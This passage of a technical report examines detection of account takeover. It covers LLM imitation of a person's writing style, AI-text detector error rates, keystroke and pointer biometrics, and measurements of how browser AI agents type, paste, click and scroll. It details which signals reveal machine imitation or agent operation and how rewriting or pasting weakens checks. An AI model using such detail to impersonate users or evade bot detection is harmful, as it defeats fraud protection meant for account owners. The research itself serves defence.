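However, the choice of reviewers also made the detector look more accurate. Gupta and Ishihara kept only people whose reviews all lay within 0.2648 of one another, so a detector with that threshold would never have raised a false alarm about their existing reviews. With ordinary owners it would raise some, and a site might have to increase the threshold to keep customers happy. Gemini's imitations were 0.300 from the owner's reviews on average, so a threshold of 0.30 might let through about half of them.

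### Why GPT-4o's wider vocabulary gave it away

Zeng and Nini tested only one model, GPT-4o, but they used six verification methods and three kinds of text: emails by 76 people, chat messages by 46 and tweets by 60. GPT-4o received samples of each target's writing and a text by somebody else, which it had to rewrite in the target's style. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and several versions and voted for the best.

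The methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence prompt. The evidence against the imitations was strongest for tweets and weakest for emails, which are what an intruder in a mailbox would write. One neural method, AdHominem, produced likelihood ratios close to 1, so it gave almost no evidence either way.

More surprisingly, some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine messages by other people. On the Enron emails, the LUAR embedding's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for imitations than for other people's genuine emails. For n-gram tracing, a much simpler method, it was 40% higher.

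Zeng and Nini explain this partly by the variety of GPT-4o's vocabulary. One measure of variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The texts compared must be equally long, because the ratio falls as a text grows and words recur. GPT-4o's imitations had a higher ratio than the owners' real messages in all three collections. They also had higher entropy, meaning their words were harder to predict. They compressed less well because compression software saves space by storing repeated passages only once, and the imitations had less repetition.

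N-gram tracing checks, roughly, what share of the short character sequences in a new text also occur in the owner's known texts. Zeng and Nini masked the content words and then used sequences of nine characters. People reuse the same phrases, so a new email the owner really wrote contains many sequences from their earlier ones. GPT-4o varied its wording where the owner would have repeated a habitual phrase, so fewer sequences matched.

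The explanation is less certain for neural methods, because nobody can directly see which features of a text an embedding responds to. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and a similar embedding, STAR, may be detecting AI text as well as verifying authorship. If so, their result is less reassuring than it looks, because a method that rejects a thief's message for sounding like a machine will also reject the owner's message if a chatbot wrote it.

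### Genre and subject matter

Most methods rejected GPT-4o's emails in Zeng and Nini's experiment, whereas 96% of the emails passed in the experiment by Wang, Tripto and colleagues. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams asked the models to write different things.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave each language model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a real text by that person, then used verification models to compare the text it wrote with the real one. The two texts said much the same thing, which makes a match more likely under any method that takes content words into account. With only the summary, about 85% of the emails still passed. Adding the samples raised this by only about 11 percentage points, and providing more samples, up to ten, made little difference. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite a stranger's text, so its subject matter couldn't give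 the imitation the same advantage.

Genre mattered even more. With five samples, between 95% and 97% of news articles passed verification, but only 50% to 66% of Reddit posts and 17% to 21% of blog posts. News and business email follow conventions that a model can already reproduce, while blogs leave more room for personal quirks. Subject matter also explains much of the news result, since about 93% of the articles passed without any samples. The worrying case for an account holder is a thief who writes about the owner's usual business in the usual format.

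Other researchers have had more success with imitation. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Alperin and colleagues showed in 2025 that more strategic attacks with language models can seriously disrupt verification systems.

None of the experiments described so far asked people to judge the imitations. Zeng and Nini warn that a message can fail verification and still fool the person who receives it, as do Gupta and Ishihara. In a payment fraud, the recipient is the person the thief needs to convince.

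### Newer models and people they already know

Newer models have replaced every model in these experiments, but they aren't necessarily better imitators. GPT 5.2 never passed Gupta and Ishihara's test, even though it is much more capable than GPT-4o. However, Mikros cites a Japanese study in which texts by OpenAI's o1 were closer in style to human writing than texts by GPT-4o, so the gap between model and human writing may be narrowing in some respects.

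In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. They gave it no writing samples, only the username of a Reddit account and the name of a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it.

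The results depended on how much the model had learned about the user from its training data. For 166 of the 565 accounts, Opus 5.5 had rated itself familiar with the user and recognised the user's real comments. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user for 74 of these accounts (45%). For 149 other accounts, it neither rated itself familiar with the user nor recognised the real comments, and it never attributed an imitation to the user.

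Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, the 45% may partly reflect how Opus 5.5 represents a user's style rather than how that user writes. An independent verification method might have rejected more of the comments. Still, the experiment suggests that people who have published a lot are easier to imitate, even for a thief who has none of their private mail. It does not show how well Opus 5.5 would imitate an unknown person from a stolen mailbox.

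These experiments also leave out models fine-tuned, or trained further, on a single author's writing. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which fine-tuning produced personalised text effectively, but they chose prompting, as did Zeng and Nini, because it is cheap and needs little skill. The low pass rates in these experiments therefore apply to a thief who makes little effort.

### How owners' writing has changed since chatbots

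Many honest people now have language models write for them. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 signed peer reviews that 47 journals had published since late September 2026. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled 770 of them (49%) as AI-generated. This practice varies between communities. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) estimates that the AI-written share of reviews at machine-learning conferences rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but finds no significant rise at the Nature Portfolio journals it examined.

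Following the same people over time shows more directly what happens to a stored profile. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, compared messages by 2,100 users of the chat platform Discord from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured how much better a recent language model, Llama 3, predicted a text than an older model did, which they had trained only on text from before 2022. A larger gap means the text has more of the patterns typical of the chatbot era. They combined this gap with six simpler features, such as sentence length and punctuation, and grouped the users by how their writing had changed.

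About 18% of users had moved towards AI style and 21% had kept away from it. Another 41% had changed moderately while writing more about AI. The remaining fifth didn't fit any group. A user in the first group might start to fail verification against a 2021 profile even if nobody else had used the account.

On Discord, messages moved towards machine prose and then back. The average gap rose 23% by mid-2023, then fell 18% from that peak during late 2023 and 2024, ending about 1% above where it started. Doshi and Li think that people began to avoid phrasing that readers associated with AI. They can't confirm this, because they had only the messages and don't know who used a chatbot. Llama 3 may also predict later messages better simply because it trained on more recent text. The data end in December 2024, so they miss the two years in which AI writing became most common.

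### Editing and rewriting

A chatbot leaves different traces when it writes an email than when it edits one. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 texts generated by eight models, and with 273,420 edited versions of human texts. The edits ranged from correcting grammar to restructuring the whole text.

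The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human writing, the same two signs that Zeng and Nini found in GPT-4o's imitations. A simple classifier using 14 style features distinguished generated texts from human ones with more than 90% accuracy for most models, but only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. Edited texts were much harder to distinguish from human ones. Editing increased vocabulary variety only slightly and lowered entropy.

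The clearest sign of editing was a change in lexical density, the share of words that carry content. Such a change also alters the share of function words, which many verification methods depend on. So if an owner only has a chatbot tidy up an email, the email may pass an AI-text detector but match the owner's stored profile less closely. Shan and colleagues didn't test verification, so the size of this effect is unknown.

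Desai and colleagues come closer to measuring it. They had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked two other runs of frontier models to name the author. On unpublished peer reviews, the models' success rate fell from about 41% to about 15%. On recent research papers, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject and the cited work still pointed to the authors.

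The models in this test had to pick the author from everyone they could name, whereas a mail provider only needs to check whether the owner wrote a message. The rewriting was also meant to hide the author's style, which someone who asks for better grammar doesn't want. But a verification method that masks content words can't use the subject matter, so a rewrite may reduce its accuracy more than it did for these models.

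Even a request for light editing can change more than the owner intended. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes a case in which a model asked only to polish a review added new information to it. A verification system that checks such a text compares the owner's profile with the model's words and some content that the model added.

### How often AI-text detectors flag human writing

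The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long, ordinary English texts. Desai and colleagues tested them on 9,687 texts they had good reason to believe were human. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them as AI-written, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a suitable prompt, flagged one. One member of the team works for Pangram, but the team also found that several general-purpose models did about as well.

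These rates are low partly because the researchers left out any text whose human authorship they doubted, such as web pages with machine-written summaries attached. On news articles published after the models' release, the false-alarm rates of the general-purpose models ranged from 0.5% to 5%. This range is uncertain because the researchers counted an article as human if Pangram classified it as human, and Pangram may have missed some that a new model had written.

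Short messages are a bigger problem for account protection. The documents in the full test collection averaged 751 words, while half of the Enron messages in the previous section had fewer than 100. Desai and colleagues cite earlier work in which Pangram's developers found that short texts are harder to classify. GPTZero flagged 0.8% of the genuine emails that Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested, which averaged 309 words. For someone who sends 33 emails a day, that would be about one false alarm every four days, and shorter messages would probably produce more. None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate for messages of one or two sentences, which are often all a thief needs to send.

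Detectors have wrongly flagged people who write in a second language much more often. A 2023 Stanford study, described in halgill's *AI Detection*, found that detectors flagged 61% of human-written essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Those detectors are long out of date, but Mikros, writing in December 2025, still lists high false-alarm rates for non-native writers among the main weaknesses of AI-text detection. The near-zero rates for Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon come from a mixed collection of English texts, so they don't show whether the rates are as low for non-native writers. A bank with many immigrant customers would need to test that on its own customers' messages.

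Different detectors can reasonably classify a person's text differently after a chatbot has lightly edited it. Desai and colleagues' benchmark counts any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words, while Pangram ignores changes below a certain amount. Under the benchmark's stricter definition, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in their comparison, correctly labelled 81% of the texts in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose.

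Older general-purpose models are less reliable at recognising human text that AI has polished. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek 3.1 could recognise human articles after Llama 3 70B had polished them. DeepSeek's score was 9% lower at a 10% polishing setting and 25% lower at a 25% setting.

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on these tools. Patrick Traynor and his colleagues at the University of Florida call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts" in *Watching the detectors*. The results for Pangram suggest this judgment is too harsh for long English texts, but it still seems fair for short messages, particularly if a false alarm would lock someone out of a bank account.

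### Weighing a machine-written message

Mikros recommends treating AI involvement as a competing hypothesis, which means comparing how well the evidence fits an owner who used AI with how well it fits an owner who wrote unaided. A likelihood ratio measures how much better the evidence fits one hypothesis than the other.

Suppose that 40% of intruders' emails read like a chatbot's work and don't match the owner's profile, compared with 2% of the emails that the owner writes unaided. If the owner never uses a chatbot, an intruder's email is 20 times as likely as the owner's to look like this, so the mismatch in style is strong evidence of an intruder. If the owner uses a chatbot for a quarter of all emails, and 30% of those look like this, the share among all the owner's emails is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%, and the ratio falls to about 4.4. If the owner uses a chatbot for every email, the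 ratio is only about 1.3, and the mismatch provides almost no evidence.

A site could recover some of the lost evidence by checking which company's model wrote the text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Imitating a person doesn't seem to remove a model's writing habits. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to sort their reviews into seven groups, one for humans and one for each of the six models, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. If an owner's emails have always shown Claude's habits and one asking for a payment shows GPT's, that is at least a reason to look more closely.

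The clue would often be weak. Some of the classifiers' most useful features were contractions such as "don't" and "I've", which appear twice in the list of features, probably because straight and curly apostrophes count as different characters. A mail program may change one kind of apostrophe to the other automatically. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Claude, and it almost never named the exact version of a model released in 2026. Owners also switch chatbots, and a thief may happen to use the same one as the owner.

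## Typing rhythm and pointer movement as marks of a person

An owner who has a chatbot write an email still types the request and clicks "Send" in their usual way. A site can therefore use keystroke dynamics (the timing of key presses and releases) and pointer dynamics (the path, speed and timing of mouse or trackpad movement and clicks) to help recognise the owner, even when the owner did not compose the text. Both also work in sessions with very little text, such as a bank transfer.

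The experiments in this section test whether a detector can tell an account's owner from another person. Their error rates don't measure how well it would recognise an AI agent.

### Hold times, latencies and overlapping keys

A website can record when each key goes down and comes up, to the nearest millisecond. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) point out in *TypeNet* that the browser doesn't ask the visitor for permission. Hold time is how long a key stays down. Inter-key latency is the time between one keystroke and the next. Acien and colleagues measure it from the release of one key to the press of the next, whereas González, Stragapede and colleagues (2024), in *Type2Branch*, measure it from press to press.

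The latency between two keystrokes depends heavily on whether it is measured from the press or the release of the first key. If someone presses H, releases it after 105 milliseconds (ms), and presses E 140 ms after first pressing H, the latency is 140 ms from press to press but 35 ms from release to press.

Fast typists often press the next key before they release the last one. If someone presses H, presses E 90 ms later, and releases H 105 ms after first pressing it, the release-to-press latency is −15 ms. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, 2026) includes the median of these negative latencies in its typing profiles, because people differ in how much their key presses overlap.

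### Why practised typing is stable

González and colleagues cite research that explains keystroke timing by two processes, a partly conscious decision about what to type and an unconscious motor process that carries it out. Someone who has typed "the" thousands of times doesn't decide when to move each finger. The motor process is a habit, much like the use of function words discussed in an earlier section, so it changes little from day to day.

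People have different typing habits because they learned in different ways, use different fingers for the same keys and have different hands. They also differ a lot in speed. The volunteers in Acien and colleagues' data typed 5.1 keys per second on average, with a spread of 2.1.

A person's typing rhythm extends across whole sequences of keys. González and colleagues found that their recurrent network had a 25% higher error rate when it processed keystrokes only forwards than when it processed them in both directions. They attribute the difference to people planning ahead, so that the keys they are about to press affect the timing of the current one.

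Decisions about what to type are less regular. A person may stop for two seconds to find a word, which is one reason to use the median latency instead of the mean. Timing also changes with the typist's condition. In *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, Subash, Song and colleagues describe research that estimates fatigue and emotion from typing. If such estimates work, a tired or upset owner must type somewhat differently from usual.

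### A simple deviation score

One of the simplest ways to check a session is to add up how far each feature is from the owner's mean, measured in units of the owner's usual spread:

score = |hold time − owner's mean| / spread + |latency − owner's mean| / spread

Suppose an owner's hold time averages 105 ms and their press-to-press latency averages 140 ms. Across sessions, these averages have standard deviations of 12 ms and 35 ms, respectively. Individual keystrokes vary much more.

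| Session | Hold time | Latency | Hold-time deviation | Latency deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner, a week later | 112 ms | 155 ms | 7/12 = 0.58 | 15/35 = 0.43 | 1.0 |
| Another person | 88 ms | 190 ms | 17/12 = 1.42 | 50/35 = 1.43 | 2.8 |

With a threshold of 2, the site would accept the owner and flag the other person. The 17 ms difference in hold time counts as much as the 50 ms difference in latency because this owner's hold times vary less. The calculation resembles Burrows's Delta but divides by the owner's variation instead of the variation in a reference collection.

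Two features are far too few in practice, since many strangers would have averages close to 105 and 140 ms. Kaluarachchi and colleagues use 24 features, 16 of which are median latencies for pairs of keys a certain distance apart on the left or right side of the keyboard.

Adding the deviations also counts some evidence twice. For example, hold times and latencies probably both increase when an owner types slowly, so the score penalises the slowness twice. The Mahalanobis distance, a related measure, corrects for such correlations. Charts in *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) show equal error rates between 10% and 21% for this measure on four typing datasets, although the paper's text gives a rate of about 35%.

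### TypeNet and its successors

Neural networks that convert typing into an embedding, like the style embeddings of text described earlier, have much lower error rates. Acien and colleagues' TypeNet takes five numbers for each keystroke: the hold time, three kinds of latency and a code for the key. It turns the whole sequence into a vector of 128 numbers.

They trained TypeNet on groups of three samples, two from the same person and one from someone else. For each group, they calculated a penalty:

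penalty = max(0, d(same)² − d(different)² + 1.5)

Here d(same) is the distance between the vectors of the two samples from one person, and d(different) is the distance from one of those vectors to the stranger's. If the distances are 0.8 and 1.2, the penalty is 0.64 − 1.44 + 1.5 = 0.70, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the stranger's vector is 1.6 away, the sum is negative, so the penalty is zero and the network stays as it is.

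Once the network is trained, a site can enrol a new customer without retraining it. The site stores the vectors of a few of the customer's typing samples and scores each new sample by its average distance from the stored vectors.

For desktop keyboards, Acien and colleagues trained the network on 68,000 people and tested it on others. The equal error rate depended on the length of each sample and on how many samples of the owner's typing they had stored:

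| Keystrokes per sample | 1 stored sample | 5 stored samples | 10 stored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.6% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 70 | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 150 | 4.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Making samples longer than 70 keystrokes, about one sentence, hardly helped, but storing more samples did. With five stored samples of 50 keystrokes each, the error rate was 9.2% on touchscreens and 2.2% on desktop keyboards.

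González and colleagues' network, Type2Branch, achieved the best results in *KVC-onGoing* (2024), a public competition using typing from more than 185,000 people. One of its improvements is to estimate how long a typical person would take over each keystroke, given the preceding keys, and subtract this from the actual time. The network receives these differences as well as the raw timings.

With five stored samples of about 50 characters each and a single threshold for everyone, Type2Branch had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. González and colleagues also report rates of 0.77% and 1.03% with a separate threshold for each person. But they set each person's threshold using the same 30 comparisons on which they measured the errors, including 20 with impostors. A bank has no recordings of the thieves who will attack a particular customer, so the single-threshold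 rates are a better guide.

The choice of threshold also makes published figures hard to compare. TypeNet's 2.2% is an average of error rates calculated with a separate threshold for each person. On the competition's desktop data, with one threshold for everyone, its rate was 6.76%. Another network, TypeFormer, had a rate of 3.25% on phones according to *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, but 9.45% in the competition.

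A site can set its threshold somewhere other than at the equal error rate. With a threshold that let in 10% of impostors, Type2Branch rejected 0.51% of the owners' desktop samples, which in this report's terms is a detection rate of 90% with a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. But to keep out 99% of impostors, the site would have to reject 12% of genuine samples, and 44% to keep out 99.9%.

### Everyday typing

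Volunteers in these tests memorised a sentence and typed it as quickly and accurately as they could, which is not how people type when they answer email.

Acien and colleagues also tested TypeNet on the Clarkson II collection, which contains the everyday typing of 103 people over two and a half years. The equal error rate rose from 2.2% to 26.8%. It was still 17.2% when they stored ten samples per person and used 150 keystrokes in each. Type2Branch had a lower error rate, 9.1%, after González and colleagues trained it further on the same collection, but they tested it on only ten people and set a separate threshold for each person.

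The long period and uncontrolled conditions of Clarkson II probably matter more than whether people compose their own sentences. In another collection, from the University at Buffalo, volunteers both answered questions in their own words and copied out a text, and TypeNet's error rate was lower on the answers (7.6%) than on the copied text (9.5%). Profiles do become less accurate with age. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) reports that error rates rose by 58% to 75%, in relative terms, over a seven-week gap.

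The system in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) had an equal error rate of 10.05% on the Buffalo answers. When it let in 5% of impostors, it rejected about 16% of genuine samples. For ordinary mail and chat, an equal error rate near 10% therefore seems more realistic than 3%.

A site that monitors a whole session can collect more evidence than a single sample provides. Subash and colleagues describe a system by Patrick Bours that raises or lowers a user's trust score after each keystroke and locks the account when the score falls too low. Bours argued for judging such systems by how many keystrokes an impostor can type before being locked out. This is arguably the most important measure for a bank, since a thief can do a lot of damage by typing a single sentence.

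### How people move a pointer

A recording of pointer movement is a list of positions and times, plus the moments when a button goes down or up. Four kinds of measurement are especially useful for describing a person:

- **Path curvature** is how far the pointer strays from a straight line. If it travels 630 pixels to reach a button 600 pixels away, the path is 5% longer than necessary.
- **The speed profile** is how speed changes during a movement. Dividing the distance between successive positions by the time between them gives the speed at each point. It usually rises to a peak and then falls, and people differ in when they reach the peak and how sharply they slow down.
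- **Corrections near the target** are the small movements that follow when the first one stops short or goes too far. Some people overshoot and come back, while others approach in two or three short steps.
- **Click duration** is the time between pressing and releasing the button, the equivalent of hold time on a keyboard.

Earlier systems used between 13 and 144 hand-picked features of mouse movement, according to the review in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (Li, Devlen and Hou, 2026).

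The target also affects how long a movement takes. Anyone needs more time to reach a small, distant button than a large one nearby. Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, describes this relationship. Its usual form for pointers is:

time = a + b log2(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. For a button 600 pixels away and 40 pixels wide, D/W + 1 is 16, so the difficulty is 4 bits. The constants a and b come from fitting a line to many movements by the same person. If an owner's a is 200 ms and b is 150 ms per bit, this movement should take about 800 ms. A button 120 pixels away and 120 pixels wide has a difficulty of 1 bit and should take about 350 ms.

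According to Fitts's law, moving a pointer to a target takes longer when the target is smaller or farther away. A site knows where its buttons are and how big they are, so it can calculate the expected time for each movement and check whether the user is faster or slower. Without this calculation, it might mistake a redesign with smaller buttons for a change of user. However, the law's two fitted constants depend on the mouse as well as the person, and many people have similar values, so the law is more useful for allowing for the page's layout than for identifying someone.

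### Error rates for pointer movement

Li and colleagues convert pointer movement into pictures and classify them with a network that others had trained to recognise photographs. Each picture covers 125 recorded positions, which is about two seconds of continuous movement at 60 positions a second, a common rate in browsers.

In their most accurate kind of picture, each row and each column stands for one of the 125 positions, in order, and each cell shows the distance between two of them. The colours also show the pointer's speed and, in some versions, its place on the screen. The table gives equal error rates for pictures that include horizontal and vertical speed.

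| Collection | People | Conditions | With screen position | Without screen position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balabit, impostors known from training | 10 | Remote office work | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Balabit, new impostors | 10 | Remote office work | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| TWOS | 24 | A stock-trading game | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| ChaoShen | 28 | Free use of identical equipment | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| DFL | 21 | Free use of their own computers | 0.8% | 2.5% |

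The 12.7% comes from only ten account owners, but it is the most relevant figure for account takeover because only that test used impostors whose movements the network had not processed in training. A bank can't train its detector on a thief whose movements it has never recorded. Li and colleagues suggest that screen position helped little in this test because new impostors may use different parts of the screen from the people in the training data.

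The other collections, TWOS, ChaoShen and DFL, have a further weakness because the researchers trained the network on the first two-thirds of each session and tested it on the last third. The owner was using the same equipment, often for the same task, only minutes later. The very low rate for DFL may also mean that the network partly recognised people's computers, since every participant used their own. In ChaoShen, where everyone had the same mouse and monitor, the rate was several times higher.

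Pointer speed helps to tell users apart. When Li and colleagues gave the network only the drawn path of each movement in the TWOS dataset, without screen position, the error rate was 20.5%. Colouring the path by speed reduced it to 12.0%. They left out button presses, so these results don't show how much click duration or the approach to a particular button would add.

They consider one picture too little evidence for a practical decision, so they average the scores of several, which lowered the error rate in all four collections. A session with a lot of browsing would soon provide enough movement for several pictures, but one with three quick clicks might not.

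### New keyboards, trackpads and phones

A new keyboard can suddenly change an owner's timing. In the earlier example, if a new laptop's keys travel less and the owner's hold time falls by 20 ms, that adds 1.7 to the score. The owner's ordinary variation in latency could then push the total past the threshold of 2.

A better verifier may cope with a change of keyboard. Some of the Buffalo volunteers used three different keyboards, and Acien and colleagues tested TypeNet on 147 of the 148 people in the collection, so their 7.6% error rate includes people who switched. But they didn't report a separate rate for those people, and it may be considerably higher.

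Switching from a mouse to a trackpad probably disrupts pointer profiles more. A long movement may take two or three strokes with the finger lifted in between, which breaks up the speed profile. If the owner taps the trackpad to click, the computer's software may determine the click duration. Browsers generally report both devices as a mouse, so a site may not detect the switch. Some DFL participants used both devices, but Li and colleagues give no separate error rate for trackpads.

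Phones have no mouse pointer, and people type on them with their thumbs and in different postures. Acien and colleagues describe a study in which recognising people across sitting, standing and walking was only slightly more accurate than guessing. Identifying the posture first helped considerably.

A network trained on typing from one kind of device does worse on another. TypeNet's error rate on phone typing was 13.7% after training on desktop typing, compared with 9.2% after training on phone typing. A network trained on phone typing had an error rate of 21.4% on desktop typing. Training one network on both kinds of typing still gave worse results than training a separate network for each device.

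Each of these TypeNet tests compared stored and new samples from the same kind of device. Kaluarachchi and colleagues studied the separate problem of recognising an owner who has moved to a different device, using data from 114 people who typed on both a phone and a tablet. They trained a small network to predict each person's tablet timings from their phone timings. Combining these predictions with some real tablet typing gave an equal error rate of 14.2% for samples of 150 keystrokes. Two older methods had rates of 24.7% and 35.0%.

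Even this method doesn't solve the problem of an owner's first session on a new device. According to the paper, each person supplied about 27 tablet samples (roughly 4,000 keystrokes) for training and tuning. A simpler approach would be for a site to keep a profile for each device and rely on other checks until the new profile has enough data.

### Short sessions, dictation and autofill

A thief making a bank transfer may type only a payee's name and an amount, which takes fewer than the 50 keystrokes used in most of the tests above. *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018) reports an equal error rate below 7% using 500 keystrokes to build a person's profile and only ten to check against it. Competing methods had rates above 20% on the same task. The 7% rate probably wouldn't hold in a real bank session, given how much TypeNet's error rate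 rose on everyday typing.

Typing rhythm is easier to check on a password than on other short texts because the owner types the same keys in the same order each time. Dibya and colleagues report an equal error rate of 3.77% for fixed passwords, using data from 133 people. They propose asking the user to retype the password whenever later typing looks unusual. The site can then compare the new sample directly with earlier ones, but this interrupts the owner.

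Dictation, autofill and pasting remove most or all of the typing. Dictated text appears as whole words or phrases without key presses, a password manager can fill in a username and password at once, and pasted text leaves at most the keystrokes of the paste command. Even an accurate verifier then has few or no hold times and latencies to compare.

A site should treat the absence of typing as missing data. If it counted this as a departure from the profile, it would flag people who dictate because typing hurts and everyone who has just installed a password manager. But a thief can also avoid the typing check by pasting text. The site could then compare only pointer movement with the owner's, and a user who moves between fields with the Tab key and submits the form with Enter produces almost none.

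## How an AI agent's typing, pointing and scrolling differ from a person's

A session with almost no typing or pointer movement is hard to match to an owner's profile, but it can be a sign that an AI agent is operating the account. Many agents fill in a whole text field at once, click without moving the pointer across the page, and scroll in sudden steps. To detect this, a site needs examples of how agents and people in general behave, but not a profile of the owner.

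### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison, FP-Agent, in May 2026. They tested five commercial agents (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two open-source ones, Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran on their companies' servers, and the other five on the researchers' computers.

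The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight by filling in a form several pages long, searching for keyboards under $50 and putting three in a shopping cart, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary of it. Every visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced each recording. A script on the page logged key presses, pastes, pointer movements, clicks and scrolls. Each agent made 1,000 runs. The 56 people, all undergraduates at the researchers' university, repeated the tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions.

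Wang and colleagues described each session with 50 numbers about behaviour, such as the median hold time and how sharply the pointer's path curved, and 418 numbers about the browser and computer, such as the screen size and the installed fonts. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify whether a person or which of the seven agents had produced each one, and tested it on the other 20%. The F1 score, averaged over the eight classes, was 0.999 with the behavioural numbers alone and 0.82 with the browser and computer numbers alone.

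### Pasted text and very fast keys

Only some of the agents typed. In the table, inter-key latency is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next.

| Operator | How text gets into a field | Hold time | Inter-key latency | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Key by key | 97.5 ms | 120.4 ms | 2.9 |
| Manus | Key by key | 52.9 ms | 1.4 ms | 6.8 |
| Skyvern | Last 20 characters key by key, the rest at once | 11.3 ms | 9.5 ms | 11.2 |
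| Browser Use | Key by key | 10.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 11.5 |
| Claude for Chrome | All at once, or key by key if told to type | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 12.6 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | 66.6 ms (shortcut only) | None | None |
| Comet | Pasted by software | 3.0 ms (shortcut only) | None | None |
| Atlas | Pasted by software | None | None | None |

The last column gives the deviation score defined in the previous section, measured against the imaginary owner described there (hold time 105 ± 12 ms, press-to-press latency 140 ± 35 ms). Browser Use holds each key for about 10 ms and waits about 5 ms before pressing the next, so its press-to-press latency is about 15 ms. Its score is 95/12 + 125/35, or about 11.5. Using the 5 ms wait in place of the press-to-press latency would barely change the score, to about 11.8.

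The average student would score 2.9 against this profile. That is correctly above the example's threshold of 2, since the student isn't the owner, but far below the scores of all four agents that typed. Even this crude score could therefore separate a human stranger from a typing agent. But it wouldn't show whose agent was typing, because the owner's copy of Browser Use would also score about 11.5.

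Browser Use typed about 65 keys a second, compared with about five for the volunteers in the TypeNet data. The agents' typing was also far more regular, with standard deviations in latency of less than 1 ms, compared with 79 ms for the students. The agents that typed text released each key before pressing the next. Wang and colleagues often saw overlapping key presses in the students' recordings but didn't include them among their 50 numbers, so a detector that measured this overlap might do even better.

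Agents also delete text, so corrections are not a sure sign of a person. The Delete key made up 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's, similar to the students' rate for Delete and Backspace combined. Manus pressed Delete before filling in a field, probably to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted it all and typed something with the same meaning, perhaps because the model had generated several versions.

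Some agents also left inconsistencies that a person wouldn't. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Command+V.

Whether a session contained a paste was the most useful single feature in the classifier that combined behaviour with browser details. But many people paste too. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. The researchers suspected that some of them were using chatbots or agents. In the main study, which blocked pasting and had other checks against bots, only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. A bank customer may simply be pasting an account number from an invoice, so a site that treated every paste as the work of a machine would raise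 many false alarms.

### Pointers that jump and pages that scroll in steps

When a person moves the pointer to a button and clicks it, the browser usually reports a stream of pointer positions along the way. In FP-Agent, each agent's click began with a single pointer event at the click location, followed immediately by a press and release. The pointer had apparently jumped there. It took no time to reach any button, so it didn't follow Fitts's law, under which smaller and more distant targets take longer to reach.

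A site cannot measure the curvature of a pointer's path from only one recorded position. Variation in curvature over a session was the second most useful feature in the combined classifier. However, a tap on a touchscreen can also produce a click with no movement before it, so a site has to know what kind of device is in use before it treats a missing path as suspicious. People who use a screen reader or voice control may also click without moving a pointer.

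The agents also scrolled differently from the students, but not all in the same way. Skyvern and Manus often moved the page instantly to a particular element, which suggests they found it in the page's code. Atlas, Claude and Comet scrolled in several short bursts, as an agent working from screenshots would. Browser Use used both methods.

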